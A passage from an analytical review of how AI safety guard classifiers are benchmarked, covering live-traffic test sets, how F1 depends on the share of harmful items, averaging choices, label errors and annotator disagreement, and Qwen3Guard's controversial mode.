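A training experiment with Roblox Guard suggests that the rules matter more than the wording. Almost half of the guard's training data was synthetic, with prompts that language models wrote from Roblox's policy. Without this data, the guard's F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval fell from 79.6 to 20.3, while its score on BeaverTails fell by only 2 points. The RobloxGuard-Eval prompts came from people, so the guard probably learned mainly Roblox's policy from the synthetic data.

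Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, built six test sets from live customer traffic. They focused on threats that a guard sold by the security company Sangfor had missed, and added some benign examples where the traffic had too few. Three sets cover jailbreak techniques, and three cover kinds of harmful content. The table gives F1 scores on four of the six sets and on the public Aegis set.

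| Guard | Aegis | Role-play jailbreaks | Help with gambling | Physical-harm misinformation | Territorial misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 87.1 | 80.5 | 50.7 | 33.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.5 | 86.3 | 63.2 | 55.4 | 21.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 83.6 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 62.4 | 0.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 85.7 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 88.8 | 10.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.2 | 68.3 | 28.8 | 66.7 | 0.9 |
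| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.8 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 63.8 | 0.1 |

The larger Qwen3Guard did about as well on role-play jailbreaks from live traffic as on Aegis, but much worse on the three kinds of content. Most of these guards' policies probably don't cover territorial misinformation, which here means false claims about national sovereignty. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were also tested on Chinese text, which Ming and colleagues think lowered their scores.

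Because the researchers chose threats that Sangfor's guard had missed, these results don't show how the guards would perform on ordinary customer traffic. For each jailbreak technique, the researchers also made a second test set by reproducing a published attack, and the live attacks were not consistently harder than the reproduced ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored lower on live role-play jailbreaks than on reproduced ones (86.3 versus 96.9), but higher on live prompts rewritten in classical Chinese (93.4 versus 61.1). Llama Guard 3 showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on live role-play jailbreaks and lower on live classical Chinese prompts.

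In *Bielik Guard*, a study of Polish guards, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) avoided selecting for difficult cases. They ran four guards on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from real users and checked how many of the flags were correct under each guard's own categories.

| Guard | Precision |
|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 77.65% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 11.36% |

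Harmful prompts are rare in random traffic, which lowers precision for every guard, but all four were tested on the same prompts, so this doesn't explain the differences between them. Based on the published rates, 66 of Bielik Guard's 85 flags were correct, compared with 65 of HerBERT-PL-Guard's 206. The two guards are the same size and caught about the same number of harmful prompts, but HerBERT-PL-Guard raised about seven times as many false alarms. Its training data included Polish translations of data sets made for other guards, while Bielik Guard's included real Polish prompts. This may have helped Bielik Guard classify ordinary safe messages correctly, but the guards also use different harm categories, which may have contributed to the gap.

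Wróbel and colleagues did not measure recall on these prompts, so Bielik Guard, though precise, may have missed more of the harmful ones. The same version had a recall of only 55.7% on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime.

### Whether larger guards have narrowed the gap

Newer guards have closed much of the gap that Lin and colleagues found between older toxicity data and chatbot prompts. In Nandwana and colleagues' tests, WildGuard scored 70.8 on ToxicChat, BingoGuard 75.7 and Roblox Guard 79.1. Roblox Guard was not trained on ToxicChat, yet it outperformed the small classifier that was, which scored 72.1 in 2023, though the two papers may have used different versions of the test set. Llama Guard 3 has about as many parameters as Roblox Guard but scored only 50.9, so size alone does not explain the improvement. More suitable training data probably helped. Roblox Guard's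 training data included WildGuard's training set, which consists of requests to chatbots, a small share of them from real logs.

How much a larger guard helps depends on the kind of harm tested. In Ming and colleagues' results, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard did clearly better than the smallest versions on gambling and physical-harm misinformation, but gained at most about 2 points on Aegis. A developer who looked only at Aegis would have missed most of the benefit of the larger model. On territorial misinformation, however, the larger Qwen3Guard scored lower than the smallest one.

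Targeted training data made a bigger difference. Sangfor's guard has only 1.7 billion parameters, and its F1 on territorial misinformation rose from 24.6 to 99.0 after the team added two to three thousand generated examples based on the prompts it had missed. Its score on Aegis hardly changed. The guard was evidently large enough to learn the category once it had examples.

Newer guards still do worse on some private tests than on public ones. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on 3,195 requests written for the AI company Reflection, many of them neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful.

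| Model | F1 on Reflection's requests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, counting only "unsafe" as harmful | 64.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, also counting "controversial" | 78.4 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 74.7 |
| Three general-purpose models | 86.1 to 88.5 |
| Iris Content Guard, Reflection's own | 88.8 |

In the same study, many models scored above 95 on several of the ten public sets. All the models from other developers except Qwen3Guard had Reflection's policy in their instructions, so not knowing the rules cannot explain their lower scores on Reflection's benchmark. Its requests may be harder because so many are borderline. Every guard also did worse on Young's newly written prompts, which likewise used professional framing where the public ones were explicit.

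The larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard did slightly worse than the smaller one, so more parameters did not help here either. The general-purpose models did better than the specialised guards from other developers, but used several times as much compute as Reflection's guard. Reflection's guard had the advantage of being trained on the policy used in the test.

Reflection's test set does not come from real traffic. Ovalle and colleagues warn that false-positive rates in production may differ from those they measured, and advise operators to set thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

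## Share of harmful items and the averaging of scores

The share of harmful items can greatly affect F1, because it ranges from 7% in ToxicChat's test half to 100% in many generated benchmarks.

### How F1 depends on prevalence

Let *r* be a guard's recall, *f* its false-positive rate and *p* the prevalence. As a share of all items, the guard's correct flags come to *pr* and its false alarms to (1 − *p*)*f*. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is twice the correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all harmful items:

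F1 = 2*pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* + *p*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *p* makes the effect of prevalence easier to see:

F1 = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

The term (1 − *p*)/*p*, which multiplies the false-positive rate, is the number of safe items for each harmful one. It is 1 at 50% prevalence, about 13 at 7% and 99 at 1%. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula.

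The table applies this to a guard with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, using the prevalences that Bassani and Sanchez list for three real benchmarks. The last column is for a guard that flags everything.

| Data | Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic with little harm | 1% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| ToxicChat, full test half | 7% | 56% | 0.68 | 0.13 |
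| OpenAI moderation set | 31% | 88% | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| XSTest | 44% | 93% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Balanced set | 50% | 94% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Set with only harmful items | 100% | 100% | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The guard is equally accurate in every row. On the smaller, human-labelled version of ToxicChat, where 12.7% of prompts are harmful, it would score 0.77 if it wrongly flagged the same share of safe prompts.

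*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* reports such a gap for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. Its F1 was 0.65 on the human-labelled ToxicChat prompts and 0.87 on 359 prompts from Aegis, 65% of them harmful. But the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on prevalence, was slightly higher on ToxicChat (0.94 against 0.92). A guard with a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 10% on both sets would get exactly those two F1 scores, so prevalence alone could explain the gap.

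A high share of harmful items can also make a weak guard look good. Without its reasoning step, Breeze Guard had an F1 of 0.82 on the same Aegis prompts, but flagging every prompt would score 0.79. Its area under the curve was only 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

*Anomaly Detection* (2021) demonstrates the problem with two artificial data sets, one easy and one hard. Changing only the share of positive items was enough to give the hard one the better F1. (The paper calls this share the "contamination rate", which has nothing to do with test items leaking into training data.)

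### Rankings that change with prevalence

Suppose guard A has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, while guard B has a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. A has the higher F1 when 50% of the items are harmful (0.93 against 0.85), but B does when only 7% are (0.74 against 0.58). Their F1 scores are equal when about 22% of the items are harmful. A would therefore score higher on the OpenAI moderation set and XSTest, where the share is above 22%, and B would score higher on ToxicChat, where it is below.

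A may still be the better guard when 7% of messages are harmful. In 1,000 messages, A would catch 14 more harmful ones than B but raise 74 more false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose A.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same reversal for two classifiers. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could pick the prevalence at which their own classifier wins, and recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of giving a single number.

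The reversal also happens with real guards. Ovalle and colleagues scored seven models on the OpenAI moderation set after removing items whose labels conflicted with their policy, which left 390 harmful texts and 1,128 safe ones. They then balanced the set by repeating randomly chosen harmful texts, without adding new ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, led on the unbalanced version with an F1 of 0.900, and Iris Content Guard was fourth with 0.873. On the balanced version, Iris came first with 0.936, ahead of DeepSeek with 0.921. Shieldstral rose from last place, with 0.733, to fifth, with 0.886.

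Each model's two scores are enough to calculate its recall and false-positive rate. Iris had a recall of about 95% and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe texts, while DeepSeek's figures were about 87% and 2%. These rates are close to those of the invented guards A and B. Shieldstral caught nearly all the harmful texts but flagged about a quarter of the safe ones, and balancing the set made those false alarms count for much less in its score.

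The same calculation can show how the models might rank at a lower prevalence. Ovalle and colleagues' own test has 1,479 harmful requests and 1,716 safe ones, a prevalence of 46%. They publish each model's F1 and the share of safe requests it flags, which is enough to calculate its recall and its F1 at a prevalence of 7%.

| Model | Recall | Safe requests flagged | F1 at 46% | F1 at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
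| Iris Content Guard | 91% | 11.6% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87% | 8.6% | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 88% | 11.1% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82% | 7.7% | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, counting "controversial" as harmful | 86% | 29.3% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 65% | 4.8% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 63% | 5.1% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 70% | 17.4% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
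| Qwen3Guard-8B, counting only "unsafe" | 50% | 5.9% | 0.64 | 0.44 |

When the share of harmful items drops from 46% to 7%, Iris falls from first place to fifth. The two GPT-OSS-Safeguard models score well below Iris at 46% but above it at 7%. The better setting for Qwen3Guard also changes.

These rankings use each model's default threshold, which an operator with little harmful traffic could raise. When Ovalle and colleagues limited Iris to flagging 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful ones. That would give an F1 of about 0.64 at 7% prevalence, higher than any score in the last column. Iris's default threshold suited the prevalence of the test, so its drop to fifth place is weak evidence about how well it separates harmful requests from safe ones.

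### Sets with no safe items

On a set with only harmful items, F1 reduces to 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is recall, and a guard that flags everything gets a perfect score. F1 makes recall look better than it is, since a guard that misses half the items still gets 0.67. In Ovalle and colleagues' results on HarmBench requests, which include no safe items, Iris has an F1 of 0.774 against the original labels, so its recall must have been about 63%.

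Benchmarks written by language models lack safe items more often than those written by people. In GuardBench's catalogue, nine of the eleven existing sets written by language models contain only harmful items, compared with seven of the thirteen written by people. A developer who tests mainly on generated sets may therefore learn little about how often a guard model flags safe content.

The share of harmful items can decide a comparison between guard models, as Bassani and Sanchez's results for the two versions of Llama Guard trained on Aegis data show. The defensive version, trained to treat ambiguous items as unsafe, had higher recall than the permissive version on all 19 of GuardBench's entirely harmful sets. On the 17 English sets that also contain safe items, the permissive version had the higher F1 on 11, including ToxicChat, XSTest and the OpenAI moderation set. Counting wins across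 all 36 sets would favour the defensive version by 25 to 11, mostly because false alarms cannot lower a model's score on the 19 sets without safe items.

A set that is nearly all harmful can also lead developers to choose a bad threshold. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tested a Polish guard on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 prompts, 97% of which are about crime. A classifier that labelled every prompt in the test portion only as crime would have an F1 of 0.910 when decisions for all categories are pooled. When the researchers used prompts from this set to choose the guard's thresholds, the guard flagged every safe text as crime. Choosing thresholds on a more balanced set fixed this, but the guard then caught fewer of the adversarial prompts.

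### Estimating precision for a deployment

An operator can estimate precision at a service's own prevalence without making a new benchmark. The formula is

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The operator takes *r* and *f* from a test and *p* from a random sample of the service's traffic that people have labelled.

Brabec and colleagues advise against removing harmful items from a benchmark to make its prevalence match the service's, because this throws away information. Reducing WildGuardTest's prevalence to 7%, for example, would leave only 71 of its 754 harmful prompts, and the margin of error on a recall of 85% would grow from about 2.5 percentage points to about 8. They recommend building a test set that measures both rates as accurately as possible, whatever its prevalence, and adjusting for prevalence afterwards.

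Small errors in *f* matter a lot when harm is rare. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, in a study commissioned by a software company. On English messages about social engineering, the service had a recall of 92.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Its precision was 95.7% on the nearly balanced test set, but the same rates would give a precision of about 18% at 1% prevalence. Tuzhykov reports a more cautious 8.3%, calculated from the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-positive rate.

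For romance scams, the service raised no false alarms, so its estimated precision is 100% at any prevalence. But the test had fewer than 120 harmless English messages in that category, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. The cautious estimate of precision at 1% prevalence is then only 20%. By the same method, a test would need about 3,800 safe messages, with no false alarms, to show that a guard flags at most 0.1% of such messages.

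The calculation also assumes that *r* and *f* are the same on the service as in the test. Brabec and colleagues state this assumption formally. Prevalence may change, but the mix of items within the harmful class and within the safe class must stay the same. A change of source usually alters both the prevalence and the mix.

Tuzhykov's results show how much the mix of messages can matter. Across all languages, the service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from third parties about harm that was still going on. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless messages made by lightly editing harmful ones, 1.3% of ordinary messages on the same topics, and none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages. A platform's false-positive rate could therefore be almost anywhere between 0% and 5.8%, depending on which kinds of harmless messages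 its users mostly send. Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic.

Even two benchmarks designed to test for unnecessary refusals can give different results for the same guard. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists false-positive rates of 26% on XSTest and 67% on OR-Bench for one of NVIDIA's guards. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal activations, likewise found that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

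Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. The ratio of the test's recall to its false-positive rate was 17.0 in patients with lower systolic blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher. A guard with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 also has a ratio of 17, so its precision is 56% when 7% of items are harmful. If the ratio fell to 3.8 on a new service, precision at the same prevalence would be 22%.

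When the safe items in a test are deliberately difficult, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends adjusting the false-positive rate to reflect a deployment's ordinary traffic. It also notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the prevalence among the items checked, and therefore the precision.

An operator can partly check whether a benchmark's false-positive rate applies to its service by measuring the share of all messages the guard flags. If the guard flags 3% of all messages, it cannot be flagging 5% of the safe ones, assuming it flags harmful messages more often than safe ones. Precision is also easy to measure directly by having people review a random sample of flagged messages, much as Wróbel and colleagues did with Polish prompts. Recall is harder to measure because the harmful messages the guard missed are scattered among all those it let through.

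### Pooled and equal-weight averages

Developers often combine several benchmarks into one score. They can pool all the items and calculate F1 once, or calculate F1 for each benchmark and average the results. In its 2026 comparison of guards, Artificial Analysis averaged the scores from three benchmarks with equal weight so that ToxicChat, the largest, would not dominate. It ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, but says it did the analysis independently.

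| Benchmark | Prompts | Share of all prompts | Share of harmful prompts | Share of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 23% | 57% | 16% |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 70% | 28% | 80% |
| XSTest | 450 | 6% | 15% | 4% |

The last two columns use the label counts given earlier for each benchmark and treat ToxicChat's filter-labelled prompts as safe. If Artificial Analysis had pooled the prompts, ToxicChat would have supplied 70% of them. The false-positive rate would have depended mostly on ToxicChat's prompts, and the recall mostly on WildGuardTest's. A pooled F1 would therefore have combined how well a guard recognises generated harmful prompts with how well it avoids flagging real users' safe prompts.

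The choice of average can determine which guard scores highest. The next table again includes guards A and B, along with a version of A that has a slightly lower false-positive rate. Each guard is assumed to have the same recall and false-positive rate on all three benchmarks.

| Guard | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | XSTest | Equal-weight average | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (recall 0.95, false positives 0.10) | 0.916 | 0.584 | 0.916 | 0.805 | 0.792 |
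| A with false positives at 0.09 | 0.921 | 0.608 | 0.921 | 0.817 | 0.807 |
| B (recall 0.75, false positives 0.02) | 0.845 | 0.746 | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.815 |

Guard A scores higher than Guard B on two of the three benchmarks but has a lower average because it scores much lower on ToxicChat. At a false-positive rate of 0.09, Guard A has the higher equal-weight average but the lower pooled score.

Weighting benchmarks equally seems better for comparing sources, since the number of prompts in a benchmark mostly reflects how its makers collected them. But each XSTest prompt then counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt, and adding a second generated benchmark would reduce the weight of real user prompts from a third to a quarter. The average also doesn't correspond to any one share of harmful prompts, so it cannot predict F1 on a particular service.

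Averages over different sets of benchmarks are not comparable either. In Ovalle and colleagues' results on requests, balancing the benchmarks raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's F1 on WildGuardTest, Aegis 2.0 and the OpenAI moderation set, but its average fell from 0.862 to 0.836. The first average includes HarmBench, where the model scored 0.955. The second leaves it out because HarmBench has no safe items and so cannot be balanced.

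Iris has the highest average on the balanced sets, at 0.949, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash at 0.935. On the same three sets before balancing, Iris, GLM and DeepSeek all average between 0.922 and 0.924. Iris's lead therefore comes from the change in prevalence, not from leaving out HarmBench. DeepSeek and GLM may have had a small advantage on both versions, because Ovalle and colleagues used those two models to decide which items to remove.

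The same choice arises within a benchmark that has several categories of harm. Micro F1 pools the decisions for all categories, while macro F1 averages the categories' separate scores. On Gadzi Język, micro F1 mostly measures performance on the crime category. Macro F1 weights all categories equally, so a fifth of the score comes from the vulgar category, which Górski and colleagues note has only four positive examples.

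### What recall and specificity add

Artificial Analysis publishes recall and specificity, both as averages and for each benchmark, and an operator can put these figures into the precision formula. An operator who has only F1 would also need the benchmark's prevalence and either recall or specificity. The separate figures also show differences that are not visible in F1. In the table of Ovalle and colleagues' results, the F1 scores of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and the stricter setting of Qwen3Guard are less than two points apart at 46% prevalence, but Qwen3Guard flags six times as many safe requests.

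The figures for individual benchmarks are more useful than the averages. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of the safe prompts in ToxicChat, 8% in WildGuardTest and 20% in XSTest, its average false-positive rate is 10%, although its rate on the pooled prompts would be under 4%. At 85% recall and 7% prevalence, its precision would be 39% using the average rate and 76% using the ToxicChat rate. An operator of a general chatbot should start from the ToxicChat figure, since ToxicChat is the only one of the three whose safe prompts came from ordinary users. That figure is also imperfect, because at low prevalence even a few harmful prompts mislabelled as safe can noticeably lower a guard's measured precision.

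*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models as judges, proposes averaging recall and specificity into one score, which does not change with prevalence. Guard A's balanced accuracy is 0.925 and B's is 0.865, so A ranks first at every prevalence. At 1% prevalence, though, A would raise about 99 false alarms per 1,000 messages to catch 9 or 10 harmful ones, while B would raise about 20 and catch 7 or 8. Many operators would prefer B despite its lower balanced accuracy.

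*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the output of language models, uses a calibrated F1, which applies the formula from the start of this section to every data set at the same chosen prevalence. This removes differences in prevalence from a comparison while keeping a single score. Someone still has to choose the prevalence, however, and guards A and B would rank in a different order at 10% than at 30%.

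## Label disagreement and the strictness of labels

The calculations so far have treated a benchmark's labels as correct. But two people can label the same prompt differently, and a guard that agrees with one of them is marked wrong under the other's label. They may disagree because one made a careless mistake, because both understood the task but judged a borderline text differently, or because they applied different policies, in which case both labels can be right. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction because the remedies differ. Better training of annotators can reduce mistakes, for example, but it won't settle a dispute over values.

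The causes are hard to tell apart in practice, since most data sets keep only the final label.

### Careless mistakes

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is unusual in keeping every annotator's labels. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the smaller of its two sets, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers then excluded 19 raters (15%) for signs of carelessness, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These signs aren't conclusive, because a very permissive rater could honestly mark everything safe. Most labelling projects use only three to five raters per item. If a project drew three raters at random from this pool for each item, at least one of the 19 would label about 40% of the items.

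Attentive raters can also misread the task. DICES asked them to judge the chatbot's last reply. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple model to each rater's labels and found some who marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot answered safely. An output guard that correctly passed such a reply would lose recall. (The analysis appears to include the 19 rejected raters, so this error may be less common among the rest.)

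*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* describes a systematic search for wrong labels in several collections, including BeaverTails and Anthropic's red-team data. The search found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 data sets. Some of the labels counted as errors may be defensible judgements, because it is hard to distinguish a mistake from an unusual opinion with this kind of search.

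*CourtGuard* checks labels in JailJudge, a set of jailbreak attempts and chatbot replies, against a safety policy from MLCommons. In one reply labelled safe, the chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. That label looks like a mistake under almost any policy that covers medical advice. In another, the chatbot says it is happy to write a fake news article that causes panic, but the published excerpt contains no article. Whether that label is wrong depends on the policy, since a reasonable one could prohibit the offer or only the article. The audit presents only labels judged too lenient, so it doesn't show how often labels are too strict.

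### What wrong labels cost

Wrong labels lower the measured score of even a perfect guard, and they lower it more when harmful items are rare. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and 2% of its labels are wrong at random. About 100 harmful prompts are then labeled safe, and about 100 safe prompts are labeled harmful. A perfect guard would score about 98% on both precision and recall, for an F1 of about 0.98.

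Suppose instead that only 700 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful. The same error rate mislabels 14 harmful prompts and 186 safe ones, which leaves 872 prompts labelled harmful. The guard flags the 700 that are truly harmful, and 686 of those count as correct. Its precision is still 98%, but its recall falls to 79% because the 186 mislabelled safe prompts count as misses, and its F1 is 0.87.

| True prevalence | Share of "harmful" labels that are wrong | F1 of a perfect guard |
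|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.98 |
| 31% | 4% | 0.97 |
| 12.7% | 12% | 0.93 |
| 7% | 21% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 67% | 0.49 |

ToxicChat is close to the 7% row. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) counts 362 toxic and 4,721 benign prompts in its test half. A random 2% error would therefore affect about 94 benign prompts and 7 toxic ones.

Errors in ToxicChat are probably not random, though, because the Perspective filter could miss toxic prompts but could not cause harmless ones to be labeled toxic. Missed prompts lower a guard's score much less than false "harmful" labels do. If annotators overlook a tenth of the harmful prompts and make no other errors, a perfect guard scores 0.95 at any prevalence. The 0.87 is therefore better read as a warning of how much a small rate of wrong "harmful" labels can lower scores than as an estimate of the highest score possible on ToxicChat.

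Random errors also narrow the gaps between guards. Of the two invented guards from the previous section, A has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and B has 0.75 and 0.02. At 7% prevalence, random errors in 2% of labels lower B's F1 from 0.74 to 0.65 but A's only from 0.58 to 0.54, so B still ranks higher. Errors that follow a pattern are more likely to distort a ranking, because one guard may make the same mistakes as the labellers while another doesn't.

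### The two releases of ToxicChat

ToxicChat has two releases, 1123 and 0124. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists scores on the two in separate columns and treats them as not comparable. The page doesn't explain what changed between releases, but published counts suggest that some labels did. The rates in the original paper imply about 722 toxic prompts and 178 jailbreaks in the whole data set, while *Toxicity Detection for Free* reports 746 and 204.

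The higher counts probably belong to the 0124 release. The *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* reports a precision of 0.7983, a recall of 0.8475 and an F1 of 0.822 for that guard on 0124. With 362 toxic prompts in the test half, no whole number of correct flags gives a recall of 0.8475, but 289 correct flags give 0.7983. The reported figures are therefore consistent with 362 toxic prompts if precision and recall are swapped on the card. Bassani and Sanchez report the same F1 for this guard, so GuardBench probably uses 0124 too.

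A net gain of 24 toxic labels is only 0.24% of the data, although more labels may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Even a gain this small can noticeably change a guard's score. Suppose 12 of the 24 are in the test half, where a guard flagged 415 prompts, including 278 of the 350 originally labelled toxic, for an F1 of 72.7. On the new labels, its F1 rises to 74.6 if it flagged all 12 relabelled prompts and falls to 71.6 if it flagged none. Two guards with the same score on the old labels could therefore be three points apart on the new ones.

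### Annotators who judge differently

Language models also disagree about what is safe, so careless human annotation can't be the only cause of label disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, label chatbot responses in the part of BeaverTails that covers drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. The researchers argue that people would probably disagree more, and that relabelling BeaverTails with other annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

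That estimate extends one category of harm to the whole data set. It also treats each label as one annotator's opinion, and a label that combines several opinions should change less often. But the basic rate is believable, because the BeaverTails annotators agreed about 82% of the time, which is near the bottom of the models' range of agreement. BeaverTails also comes without detailed labelling guidelines, so some of the disagreement among the models probably reflects different definitions of "unsafe".

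Detailed instructions don't eliminate disagreement between labellers. For *LionGuard*, a classifier for Singaporean English, Foo and Khoo (2024) had three language models label 138,000 forum comments. The instructions defined seven categories of harm and gave examples of local slang. All three models gave the same safe-or-unsafe label to only 72.2% of the comments. Whenever the labels differed, two of the three possible pairs of models disagreed, so an average pair disagreed on 18.5% of the comments. Foo and Khoo took half the comments from threads likely to contain unsafe material, which may have raised this rate.

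Foo and Khoo had to decide whether a comment needed votes from two of their three models or from all three to be labelled unsafe. They chose three, because those labels matched their own expert labels better. Requiring a unanimous vote makes the labels more lenient, even though the texts and labellers stay the same. Foo and Khoo had also dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, because it marked nearly everything unsafe. If they had kept it and let one vote make a comment unsafe, almost the whole data set would have been labelled unsafe.

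In DICES, the safety experts were much stricter than the crowd. Their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations: the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse was true of 4%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such a lopsided difference, particularly as each crowd majority comes from about a hundred raters. The experts came from the team that writes the guidelines for raters, and they may have applied the rules more fully.

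This difference is large enough to make DICES a poor test of guards. GuardBench lists half of the 350 conversations as unsafe, which fits the experts' labels. The crowd's majority called about 24% of the conversations unsafe. If GuardBench does use the experts' labels, a guard that reproduced the crowd's verdicts would have a precision of 83% and a recall of 40%, for an F1 of 0.54. The best of the 13 models that Bassani and Sanchez compared scored 0.34, and flagging every conversation would have scored 0.67. The questions for DICES raters covered political controversy and brand promotion as well as the usual harms, so a low score may mostly mean that a guard has no rule against such content.

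Expertise doesn't always make annotators stricter. Foo and Khoo cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label a text as hate speech.

Raters' backgrounds may matter too, but the evidence in DICES is modest. Aroyo and colleagues compared how much raters agreed within each racial or ethnic group. Latino raters agreed most on one measure, and white raters agreed most on two others. Each group had only 13 to 25 members after careless raters were removed.

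Oesterling and colleagues compared the majority verdict of each group to see what the groups disagreed about. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds warmly and changes the subject. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Most raters with a college education called this unsafe, while most with a high school education or less called it safe. The researchers don't claim that age or education caused these judgements, and a few striking conversations can't establish a general pattern. But both judgements are defensible in each case, and a benchmark that keeps only the overall majority label would count one of them as wrong.

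### How Qwen3Guard's third label works

Policy differences are easier to study when one guard can apply two levels of strictness. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial". Controversial texts are those whose harmfulness depends on context or might reasonably be judged differently in different applications. They count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains how the Qwen Team found enough controversial examples to train on. The team had noticed that the mix of training examples affects a guard's strictness. When they doubled the share of safe examples, the guard began to pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged. They used this effect in four steps:

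1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, they trained two models, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones.
3. Both models labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the text became controversial.
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The team then split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct labels in each half. The report describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples, but the team's observation implies the opposite, so the two descriptions are probably swapped.

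A controversial text is therefore one on which two versions of the same model disagree, whether or not people do. The method finds texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the two modes work much like a low and a high threshold on a single score.

The table gives F1 scores on prompts for the 8-billion-parameter version and for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the strongest competing model in the comparison. The averages for the two fixed modes are calculated from the seven scores above them.

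| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

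### The published average of 90.0

The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard, three points ahead of PolyGuard. According to a note under their table, this average uses the score from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. If either mode is used for every benchmark, Qwen3Guard falls slightly behind PolyGuard. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, drops from a published 88.1 to 84.7, which is also below WildGuard-7B's 85.8.

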